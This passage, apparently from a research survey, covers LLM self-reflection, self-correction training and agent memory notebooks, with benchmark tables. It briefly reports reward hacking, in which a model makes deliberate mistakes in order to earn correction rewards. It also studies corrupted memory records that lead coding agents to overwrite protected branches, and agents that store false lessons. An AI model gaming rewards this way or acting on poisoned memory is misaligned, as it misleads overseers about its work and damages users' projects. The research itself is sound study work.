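Step 4 is unusual because it rewards the model for writing reflections that work, whether or not they sound convincing. Step 5 resembles STaR, but the hint is a reflection instead of the correct answer. The system also saves reflections that led to success, and the model can read them when it reflects on later tasks.

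The team tested this on FrozenLake, where the model must cross a grid without falling into holes; Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets; and HotpotQA with a search tool. One comparison version replaces the reflection with the full record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better. The figures are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | No saved reflections | First attempt, no reflection |
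|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because neither version saves reflections. Both versions had the same feedback available, and writing a reflection raised the reward by 0.01 to 0.28. This is some of the best evidence so far that a self-written analysis adds something beyond the failed attempt and its outcome.

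Most of Qwen3-4B's improvement on Sokoban came from retrying with its first attempt in view, which raised its score from 0.06 to 0.59. Reflection added another 0.28. On FrozenLake, retrying without reflection did much worse than GRPO, and the method with no saved reflections only matched GRPO.

The two games also suit reflection unusually well. The model gets a list of possible actions but not the rules, which are the same in every round. A reflection that boxes can't be pulled, for example, would help in every later round of Sokoban. Questions in HotpotQA have less in common, and the gains there were smaller.

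Some related systems use written lessons for longer. *LANPO* (2025) keeps a pool of principles from past attempts and uses them to guide some new attempts, while rewards alone determine what the model learns. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) continues after the model's release, repeatedly extracting lessons from its use, training them into the weights, and collecting new trajectories from the updated model.

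### Scoring the old attempt again

A teacher doesn't have to write a new answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), it goes back over the old one. Their method, SDPO, adds feedback to the model's input and computes how likely each token of the original attempt would have been with that feedback. The feedback can be an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt at the same question. The advantage of the token yₜ is:

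Aₜ = log [ P(yₜ | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(yₜ | question, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose a failed attempt contains "20 + 10 = 30", and the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.6. After reading a successful attempt that multiplies 0.8 by 0.9, it might give the plus sign only 0.1. The plus sign's advantage is then log(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79. The token "30" would get an advantage near zero, because it correctly completes "20 + 10 =". SDPO would therefore penalize the decision to add, whereas GRPO gives every token an advantage of −0.58. SDPO also scores the tokens the model could have written instead, so training moves probability from the plus sign to better options.

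Changes in the model's own probabilities indicate roughly where the error is and what to replace it with, without the model writing an analysis. If the feedback includes a correct solution, though, the teacher may simply favour that solution. The student then learns the answer to one question and improves on others only if the same changes apply to them.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems. SDPO raised the model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The training and the final scoring apparently used the same problems, and half of the final tests were also available in training. The comparison is still fair, but the scores don't show how well the model would do on new problems. For science questions and tool use, the team held out test questions, and the only feedback in training was a successful attempt. On these tasks, SDPO averaged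 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

The team also varied what the teacher reads before it scores the attempt.

| What the teacher reads | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Adding the failed attempt made the results worse. When the teacher wrote new programs before training, 30.0% of them produced the same output as the original failure if it had read the failed attempt, compared with 10.1% if it hadn't. LTE's list of final answers may avoid this problem because it leaves out the reasoning that led to them.

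SDPO can learn from a question that it has never solved, as long as the feedback contains more than "wrong". The team tested this on nine very hard programming problems, training the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO, which trains on the feedback, found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for attempts with feedback on earlier ones in the input. Independent attempts also beat attempts with feedback in the input on GAIA.

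SDPO depends on a model that can use the feedback it reads. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO. A larger model can write the feedback instead, as GPT-4o did when *MulFeRL* (2026) used SDPO as a baseline, but then the feedback is no longer self-generated.

### Training a model to correct itself

An older line of work trains self-correction as a skill. Stav and colleagues found that, without such training, having a model review its answer helps on some tasks but not others. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, SCoRe. The model answers a question, is told there might be an error, and answers again. Rewards during training are based on an answer key, but after training the model isn't told whether its first answer was right.

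The first approach, fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own corrections, failed in two ways. The model learned to fix the mistakes in its training examples, but as its first answers changed, it got worse at fixing its new mistakes. It also stopped changing its answers on the second attempt. One version scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

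Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts solves the first problem but not the second. The model can earn full reward on the training questions either by learning to improve a wrong answer or by learning to get the first answer right and then repeat it. Repeating is easier to learn, and once the model rarely changes its answers, it produces few corrections for training to reward.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus of α × (R₂ − R₁), where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers. With α = 10, the second answer earns the following:

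| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

A model rewarded for correcting its answers could get more reward by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing this behaviour in their own experiments with such rewards. It doesn't seem to have happened in SCoRe's maths training, where first answers improved too.

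| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition maths | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points between first and second answers to a gain of 4.4. SCoRe mostly taught the model not to spoil right answers, which accounts for 14.4 of those points. Only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points better than the first answers from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the model had to generate twice as many answers.

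Revising answers does seem to be worth the extra computation when combined with voting. With 32 answers per question, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5. On programming, SCoRe's second answers were 12.2 points better than its first, and most of that gain came from fixing wrong answers.

Later methods mostly add an explicit check between the two answers. *PAG* (2025) found that SCoRe only partly stopped a small Qwen model from repeating itself. Its own method has the model judge its answer and revise it selectively. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains correction one step at a time, and describes two other successors, S²R and SPOC, that also train the model to verify its solutions. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses GRPO to train a vision-language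 model that writes code to reproduce a chart and then corrects it.

This training requires a model that already has some reasoning ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and then gave them maths problems with their own wrong solutions. The models did not learn to correct themselves in Korean, and their reasoning did not improve much.

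Training with SCoRe also does little to help a model defend a right answer against a bad argument. Abbasloo and Cheng retrained two open models with the method and showed them objections to their answers, written by 17 challengers. When the answer was right and the objection wrong, Qwen3-8B kept its answer 53.4% of the time before training and 49.6% after. Gemma-2 9B improved only from 24.8% to 31.9%.

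The paper's own method trains a model on criticism it writes itself. The model answers, argues against its answer without seeing the correct one, judges whether the argument holds, and answers again. It is rewarded for both answers and for the judgment, but not for the argument. After training, both models kept 89.4% of their right answers when the objection was wrong. They also became more resistant to correct objections, and Qwen3-8B accepted only 58.3% of them, down from 84.0%. The average of its two rates rose from 68.7% to 73.8%, so it had become somewhat better at telling good objections from bad ones.

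## Testing whether the analysis adds anything to the label

A model that improves after writing error analyses may have improved for another reason. The answer key may have supplied the useful information, or the solver may have had more attempts. Researchers can check by comparing the full system with versions that leave out one part or replace it with something useless.

### Seven comparisons

Suppose the solver has a note from the discount question, "multiply the fractions that remain", and must now answer a question about a price that rises and then falls. The table shows what replaces the note in each comparison.

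| Comparison | What the solver gets instead of the note | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | Nothing | The solver could already answer the new question |
| Retry baseline | More attempts, using the same computation | Extra attempts sometimes succeed by luck |
| Label-only baseline | The discount question and its answer, 28% | The answer key did the work |
| Note from a different question | Advice on counting objects in a photo | Any sensible advice helps |
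| Scrambled note | The note's words in random order | Extra text, or a single word such as "multiply", is enough |
| Lessons from successes only | Notes on questions the solver got right | Mistakes teach nothing extra |
| Raw trajectory | The full attempt that ended in 30%, marked wrong | The solver can learn from the attempt without an analysis |

The label-only baseline, which gives the solver only earlier questions and their answers, is the most direct test of what an analysis adds. Suppose a solver scores 60% with no lesson, 67% with this baseline, and 70% with error notes. The analysis accounts for only three of the ten points gained from the notes.

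Most experiments include only one or two of these comparisons, and the results so far are mixed. LTE, which lists wrong answers, beat extra attempts without the list. Self-Direction clearly beat plain retrying on only one of four tests. On image tasks, asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes helped more than the notes. In the 3D-design task, correct answers alone usually did better than corrected reasoning.

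The test also needs many questions because, as with acceptance tests, a useless note can raise the score on a small set by chance.

### Mistakes with and without explanations

Alazraki and colleagues tested whether adding an explanation helps when the prompt already contains both a wrong and a correct solution. They used seven models, including Llama 3 70B, WizardLM and four versions of Cohere's Command models. The questions came from four maths datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems.

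Every prompt contained eight worked examples. In one version, each example had only a right solution. A second version put a wrong solution before the right one, and a third also explained the mistake.

One example asks for the calories in a box of four bags, each with 20 cookies at 20 calories apiece. The wrong solution finds 400 calories in a bag, then divides by four. The right solution reaches 1,600. The explanation is that the solver should have multiplied by the number of bags. A capable reader could probably see this by comparing the two solutions.

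The models then solved new questions, corrected wrong solutions, or judged whether a solution was right. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the version with right solutions only. The measure for judging solutions is the F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms.

| Task | Mistakes with explanations | Mistakes without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a new question | −0.3 | +1.6 |
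| Correcting a wrong solution | +2.1 | +4.4 |
| Judging a solution | −0.6 | +5.6 |

Scores were higher without the explanations in 88% of the comparisons across models, datasets and tasks. On new school maths questions, the seven models averaged 71.4% with correct solutions only, 72.6% with explained mistakes and 75.1% with unexplained mistakes.

Adding incorrect solutions makes the prompt longer, and length alone might help. A comparison prompt therefore used 14 correct solutions, which took up about as much space as eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The pairs still did better in over 80% of cases, so the incorrect solutions seem to contain something useful.

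The models could also produce decent explanations of errors without seeing any in the prompt. Four annotators rated 300 of the models' explanations from 0 to 2. The average was 0.68 after prompts with right solutions only, 0.98 after pairs of right and wrong solutions without explanations, and 1.01 after pairs with explanations. This shows that a model can work out what went wrong when asked to, but not that it does so silently while solving a new question.

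The result has several limits. The models are now old, and the solver's own mistakes and analyses were not tested, since other, weaker models made the mistakes and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The same eight examples also came before every question, whereas a notebook retrieves notes for similar questions.

The correct solutions also included full working, which gives much more information than a label such as 28%. An agent that fails a task often has no correct solution to compare with its attempt. An explanation may be more useful in that case, which this experiment didn't test.

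### Do agents use the lessons they store?

A lesson in a model's input can also have no effect on what the model does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging the stored experience in four memory systems and measuring whether the agents did worse. The systems were ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, which gives several agents a shared memory. The study covered 13 models and nine sets of tasks, though each system ran on only some of them.

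The team distinguished raw trajectories, which were all successful, from condensed lessons, which came from both successes and failures. They emptied the trajectories, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, or replaced them with unrelated remarks or rows of symbols.

Damaging the trajectories usually lowered performance a lot, except on knowledge questions. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, G-Memory with Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of tasks. Replacing its reference examples with unrelated trajectories lowered success to 47.8%, which is 41 fewer tasks out of 134. Replacing its lessons with symbols lowered success to 77.6%, a difference of one task. The pattern was the same with GPT-5.2.

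The agents might have ignored the lessons because the trajectories were more useful. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so it gives a cleaner test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupted lessons, unrelated remarks and symbols all did about as well as the real lessons, and sometimes slightly better. Damaged lessons did not consistently harm Gemini 3 Pro or two Qwen models either. So some of ReasoningBank's benefit seems to come from something other than the meaning of its lessons.

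This complicates Ouyang and colleagues' finding that short lessons work better than whole trajectories. If symbols can work nearly as well as the lessons, the trajectories may have done worse partly because long records distracted the agent.

The finding also applies to self-generated lessons. In ExpeL, Zhao and colleagues had six Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, write their own lessons. The larger models solved more tasks, but damaging the lessons made little difference at any size.

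Some of these tests are weaker than they sound. The paper's example of a corrupted lesson replaces only a few words and leaves most of the advice readable. The symbols are a stricter test. A stable average success rate also doesn't prove that the agent ignored the lesson, because the lesson may have helped it succeed at some tasks and made it fail at as many others.

Successful trajectories also show an agent which commands the software accepts, so they may matter as much for their format as for their strategy. Because all of the trajectories were successes, the study can't show whether adding an analysis makes a failed attempt more useful.

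### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why condensed lessons had so little effect. One is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. To study this, they looked at web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In some, the lesson drew the agent away from its goal. In others, the agent relied on wrong assumptions about a page or concluded too early that it had finished.

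In one failure, the agent had to list a particular brand's phone chargers. It typed the brand into the search box, saw unrelated products, and reported that there were no matching chargers, following a lesson about missing results. Without lessons, it pressed Enter after typing and found the chargers.

Another example casts doubt on some of the verdicts. The agent had to give the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The accepted answer concerned order 170, which the paper elsewhere dates to May 2023. The agent's rejected answer concerned an order from October 2022, so the lesson may have led it to the right order.

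The second reason is how the models process their input. The team used gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. Lessons had little influence at any layer, while the agent's current attempt dominated the later layers. But a model should give little weight to a useless lesson, so this measurement can't show whether the model was biased or the lessons were bad.

Finally, the model may already be able to do the task without trajectories or lessons. With Qwen3-32B, ExpeL scored 62% on one set of multi-step knowledge questions, and between 63% and 65% when trajectories or lessons were damaged. On another set, it scored 48%, and between 43% and 47% with the same kinds of damage. Even the trajectories made little difference on these sets, though each had only 100 questions.

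### When the content of a reflection mattered

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) obtained almost the opposite result in *SRPO* by using reflections for training. SRPO is closely related to SDPO, which rescores an old attempt after adding feedback. The main difference is that in SRPO the model writes the feedback itself, as a reflection.

1. The model attempts a training question and receives the outcome.
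2. It writes two to five bullet points on what went wrong or right and what to do next time.
3. The system puts these points above the question. The same model, with this text in its input, acts as the teacher.
4. The model attempts the question again without the reflection, and the teacher scores every token of that attempt.

As in SDPO, a token scores higher the more the added text raises its probability. Training raises the probability of tokens that score above the attempt's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The model gets no reflection at test time.

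The team then repeated the training with damaged reflections. In the swapped version, each question came with a reflection of nearly the same length on a different question from the same batch. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

| What the teacher reads | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
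|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the same question | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| The same general advice every time | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Only whether the last attempt was right | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Reflection with its sentences shuffled | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Reflection on a different question | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Reflection with its words shuffled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Nothing | 65.8% | 54.2% |

A swapped reflection did barely better than none, so extra text and a familiar format can't explain the gain. In the label-only baseline (third row), the teacher had the same verdict but no analysis, and the model scored 6.1 points lower on AIME and 7.9 points lower on WebShop. The WebShop gap is better evidence because AIME has only 30 problems. A 6.1-point gap there is less than two problems, although the team averaged several training runs.

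Reflections by the larger Qwen3-32B worked slightly less well than the model's own, reaching 71.5% on AIME and 62.4% on WebShop. Self-written analysis may suit the model better because it refers only to methods the model can use.

The paper's sample reflection, on the area of a triangle, contains the complete solution (base 4, height 3, area 6), which makes it more a worked answer than an error analysis. Replacing the reflection with a worked solution would show how much the analysis itself contributes, but Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

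It's also odd that shuffling the sentences removed nearly all the benefit, since separate bullet points should still make sense in a different order. The paper is also inconsistent about details such as the learning rate and which model rated the reflections. The result is important enough that someone should replicate it independently.

### Lessons from failures and from successes

If mistakes are especially informative, removing the lessons from failures should lower a system's score. Three recent systems tested this, with very different results.

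*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anchor, a notebook of lessons. After each run, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each a success or a failure, and writes a lesson from it. To decide whether to accept a lesson, the system replays the decision with and without the lesson and compares the probabilities of the possible actions.

Anchor keeps a lesson only if it changes those probabilities enough and in the right direction. A lesson from a good decision has to make the chosen action more likely, while a lesson from a bad one has to make it less likely or make another action the top choice.

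Anchor measures the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. Lessons from failures must score at least 0.12 bits to pass. With two possible actions, a lesson that cuts the probability of the bad one from 50% to 20% scores 0.07 bits and fails, while one that cuts it to 10% scores 0.15 bits and passes.

*Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested MERIT, a notebook for database queries. When Qwen2.5-7B's first query is wrong, the model gets seven chances to repair it, with an outside verdict after each. If a repair works, MERIT stores the change that fixed the query. If all seven fail, it stores the last change as a failed repair, without a reason.

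*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced U-Mem. When the solver fails, U-Mem queries stronger Gemini models for a correct solution, and the agent compares it with the failed attempt. The lessons from failures therefore aren't purely self-generated.

The table compares the three systems. For MERIT, "no lessons" means seven plain repair attempts.

| System and test | No lessons | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
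|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, ALFWorld | 61.2% | 86.8% | 83.8% | 96.3% |
| MERIT, Spider | 66.3% | 69.7% | not reported | 69.8% |
| U-Mem, HotpotQA | 37.8% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |

Anchor provides the best evidence that lessons from failures add something to lessons from successes. With both kinds, the agent solved 38 more of the 402 test tasks than with success lessons alone. But removing either kind also leaves the agent with fewer lessons, and Yin and colleagues don't report a comparison that keeps the number of lessons the same. "Success" and "failure" also refer to single decisions rather than whole runs, so a failed run can produce success lessons.

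The acceptance test mattered more than the kind of lesson. When Anchor kept every lesson of both kinds, success was 73.4%, well below its result with either kind alone after filtering. Keeping only lessons that made a large change, in either direction, raised success to 74.9%. Most of the gain came from also checking the direction of the change, which suggests that many lessons push the agent the wrong way.

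Leaving out the failures lowered MERIT's score by only 0.13 points on Spider, or about one question in 1,034, and by 0.09 points on BIRD, a harder set of database questions. We can learn little about error analysis from this, because MERIT records only that a change failed. An entry like "adding these percentages didn't work" rules out one wrong method but leaves many others possible.

Vo and colleagues also tested written reflections on failed attempts, with the same seven chances. On BIRD, reflections scored 51.2%, versus 48.4% for MERIT and 47.4% for plain retrying. On Spider, they scored 68.4%, between retrying and MERIT. The BIRD result is one of the better signs that a written analysis can beat both a retry and a record of past changes. However, reflections used about 2.4 times as many tokens as retrying, so the comparison didn't hold computation equal.

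For U-Mem, the gap between lessons from failures and lessons from successes is 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500. Wu and colleagues argue that lessons from failures extend what the model can do, but a gap this small could be chance. Either kind of lesson on its own provided most of the 14.6-point gain. Both may have taught the model much the same things, such as how to work through a question that needs several facts.

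### What could reconcile the results

The lessons differ in how specific they are, which probably explains a good part of the disagreement. One sample lesson in Zhao and colleagues' study is to refine a search when the results are unrelated, which a capable agent would try anyway. SRPO's reflections address the exact question the model is training on. In the SRPO experiment, fixed general advice scored only two points higher on AIME than no reflection.

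The findings in Anchor are consistent with both sets of results. Of 2,785 candidate lessons, most barely changed the probabilities of the agent's next action, as we would expect if agents ignore typical lessons. A minority had a large effect, and a notebook of lessons selected from that minority did much better. An experiment that damages a whole collection of mostly useless lessons could easily miss the effect of the few that matter.

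Specific lessons can help even when they don't closely match the question. In MERIT, random notes with the same broad type of error did almost as well as the most similar notes, scoring 0.09 points lower on Spider and 0.05 lower on BIRD. The types were very broad, since a single type covered 85% of the initial failures on Spider. Excluding notes from the same database lowered scores more, by 0.9 points on Spider and 2.7 on BIRD. The useful details may have been facts about a particular database, such as how its tables connect.

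The kind of task matters for a similar reason. A model's earlier training can't have covered the layout of a private database, but it may have covered the facts behind a general-knowledge question. In the experiments that trained on reflections, gains were larger in games with unstated rules than on HotpotQA.

But task type can't explain everything, because damaged lessons made little difference on ALFWorld, where Anchor's lessons raised success by 35 points. The agents in the damage experiments also had successful trajectories in their input, which Anchor's agent didn't. A lesson may add little when the agent can copy a complete example.

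Stronger models may need less help. U-Mem's lessons raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA by 14.6 points, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's by only 5.2. A strong model may also infer the rule by comparing a wrong solution with a right one, which would make the explanation redundant. However, weaker models aren't necessarily better at using lessons. Damaging the lessons had little effect on small Qwen models too. Among the failures that lessons caused on shopping tasks, distraction accounted for 79% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

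How a system uses the lesson may also matter. When the lesson is in the prompt, the solver has to recognise that it applies and use it while producing the answer. In SRPO, the reflection changes the scores of individual tokens, and training accumulates small changes over 500 rounds. A useless reflection barely changes the teacher's probabilities, so it has little effect on the weights. Removing the worst 8% of reflections raised the AIME score only from 73.3% to 73.6%.

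An and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on corrected solutions with explanations worked slightly better than fine-tuning on corrected solutions alone, whereas Alazraki and colleagues found that adding explanations to prompts lowered scores. Both teams used explanations written by GPT-4, but they tested different models, and only the fine-tuned models saw tens of thousands of examples. A direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning would have a model write notes on its own errors, then put the notes in one copy's prompt and train another copy on them, with a label-only baseline for each.

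## How the loop goes wrong in use

The discount note is true, but a solver can still get a question wrong by following it. Suppose 20% of a town's voters are under 30, 10% are over 70, and the question asks what share belongs to either group. The answer is 30%, because nobody is in both groups. A solver that multiplies the remaining fractions gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and answers 28%. The note may make this mistake more likely, because its corrected example uses the same two percentages and has the answer 28%.

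### Lessons applied to the wrong question

The full five-part note might prevent this mistake, since its general strategy is to check whether the percentages apply to the same amount. Here they do, so the solver should add them. But the check fails if 20% of voters are under 30, 10% are left-handed, and the solver needs the share who are one or both. Both percentages apply to all voters, but adding them counts young left-handers twice. If handedness doesn't depend on age, the correct answer is now 28%. Adding works only when the percentages apply to the same whole and the groups don't overlap. The discount failure gives the analyst evidence for only the first of these conditions.

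*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) measured this kind of harm. The experiment had an agent write a free-form lesson after each task, then compared the agent's performance with and without the lesson. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but hurt performance on boundary cases, where the lessons no longer hold. Broad, vague lessons did more damage than specific ones. Errors also accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when the only test was whether a lesson improved performance on the task it came from, a weakness that Mistake Notebook Learning's acceptance test shares.

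A misapplied lesson raises accuracy on questions like the original and lowers it on questions that only look similar, so an overall average can hide the problem. The paper proposes trying each lesson temporarily on the target task, boundary cases and old cases, then keeping or narrowing it according to the results. For the discount note, the boundary cases should include both voter questions. But someone has to think of these cases, and a model that hasn't learned where its rule stops applying may not test them.

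A condition can also disappear after the analyst writes it down. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source memory systems on facts with conditions attached. In one text, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold. Asked about a day when Thorne's motivation was 5, the model answered that he might still tinker.

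All four systems lost critical details when the texts spread a condition over several sentences. Using a stronger model inside the memory system didn't generally help. Storing every conversation word for word avoided the loss but made scattered facts harder to retrieve. An error note that begins "only when" can lose its condition in the same way each time a system shortens or merges it, which is another reason to keep the note linked to the original failure.

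### Lessons that the solver doesn't find or use

Zhao and colleagues found that agents often do just as well when their lessons are damaged, which suggests that they ignore many of them. But Garg and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model answering the questions in their study, nearly always used an accurate memory when it received one. The main exception was questions about people who weren't in the memory, which the model sometimes answered with another person's habits. Most failures happened earlier, when the system summarised the information badly or didn't retrieve it.

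However, many of MemFail's questions ask fairly directly for a stored fact. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The user makes a vague request, such as "book that flight", and the model has to work out the missing details from old conversations and enter them in a tool. The best ordinary retrieval method had an F1 score of about 31 out of 100, and supplying the right memories raised this to about 54.

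Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, even though better retrieval could recover only 23 points and the model lost another 46 with the right memories in its input. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of those 46 points, since expert reviewers approved only 87% of the memory histories they sampled. The main tests also used Qwen2.5 models, which are much older than GPT-5-mini.

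Using error notes is probably closer to what Mem2ActBench tests than to what MemFail tests. A question about voters doesn't mention an earlier failure on a question about discounts, so the solver has to recognise the connection itself.

MemFail's method of diagnosis also works for error notes. Developers can check in order whether the lesson is in the store, whether it still says when it applies, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the solver used it. For the last check, they can replace the note with an unrelated one and see whether the answers change. The right fix depends on which step failed. In MemFail, retrieving more memories helped on tasks where retrieval was the problem, but did little where the summaries had already dropped the important detail.

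### Errors that come back

A solver may repeat a mistake even after the notebook has a lesson about it. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through 500 training tasks from Formula, the financial calculation test, and found 142 failures using the answer key. They turned the written description and diagnosis of each failure into a vector and counted two failures as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.8.

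By this measure, 115 of the 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five. The agent had been storing lessons throughout. But these counts measure similarity between diagnoses, and models tend to give the same diagnosis for different mistakes. We would also need the same counts from a run without lessons to know how many repeats the notebook had prevented.

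Adding lessons to a notebook without editing or deleting any can make a model much less accurate. On FiNER, the financial tagging test, accuracy with such a notebook peaked at 56.95% on separate validation questions after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the notebook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%.

This collapse probably happened mainly because the model lost track of what it had to produce, rather than because of false advice. The share of responses with no usable final answer rose from 17.6% to 71.8%. The system put the entire notebook in the input, and retrieving only a few notes would avoid much of the problem. *Hippo* (2026) also reports that an agent that keeps accumulating experience without consolidating it can perform worse than its no-memory baseline.

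To address this, DeepEdu-F lets the analyst rewrite, merge and delete entries as well as add them. An entry can be deleted once the model has marked it harmful at least four more times than helpful. DeepEdu-F also gives the analyst up to five similar past failures, all confirmed by the answer key or by running the code, so the analyst can notice recurring mistakes. The table shows test scores with Qwen3-4B.

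| What the analyst can do | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Only add entries | 53.6% | 70.0% |
| Add and merge | 60.0% | 78.0% |
| Add, rewrite, merge and delete | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Only add, but read past failures | 57.9% | 78.0% |
| All edits, and read past failures | 59.7% | 80.5% |

Merging alone produced most of the gain on Formula and scored slightly higher than the full system on FiNER. Showing the analyst past failures, also tested alone, raised the number of correct answers on Formula by 16 out of 200. These are single runs, and a higher score doesn't directly show that fewer mistakes recurred. Still, looking at earlier failures before writing another lesson takes little extra work, and it gives the analyst outside evidence that it wouldn't otherwise have.

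### False facts and false lessons

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one false record can do. Its coding agents keep facts about a project from one task to the next, such as whether the project's rules protect a branch (a separate line of development) from being overwritten. If the record wrongly lists a branch as unprotected, the agent may overwrite work it should have left alone. The team changed one record in each of 150 tasks and kept everything else the same.

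| State of the record | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the false record recovered less than 7 of the 42 points lost, because the agent still didn't have the fact it needed.

Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, StateWise removes or changes one relevant memory record at a time and checks whether the planned action changes. If it does, StateWise verifies the record by inspecting the project or asking the developer, saves any correction, and has the agent plan again. A separate check then decides whether the new action may go ahead. StateWise did better than the agent with correct memory, so the extra checking probably caught other mistakes too.

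The correction also lasts. In sequences of four tasks, agents completed 92.7% of the last three correctly when StateWise was running, compared with 1.0% when the false record stayed in place. Telling the agent to refresh its information was much less effective, reaching 42.0% on a similar set of 150 tasks, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

These records are facts about a project, and an agent can do without advice more easily than without facts. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with lessons, using customer-service tasks for which the system had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be false. They ran the tasks 60 times in each condition.

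| Lesson in the input | Made the error in the lesson | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| False lesson | 50% | 40% |
| Lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

Deletion accounted for more than half of the improvement here. The agent made the error in 30% of runs even without the false lesson, so the lesson reinforced an existing tendency.

In another experiment, false rules did little harm compared with having no rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave an agent either useful or false rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 40% of the tasks with the useful rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with the false ones, so the false rules 
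made a difference of about one task compared with no rules. An agent may be able to abandon bad advice when an app returns an error, whereas overwriting a branch may produce no error.

### False lessons that later runs confirm

Zhu and colleagues call one source of false lessons the "Self-Confirmation Trap", in which an agent makes a mistake and then endorses it in the lesson it stores. In their example, an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for booking changes. The agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects it. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the stored lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

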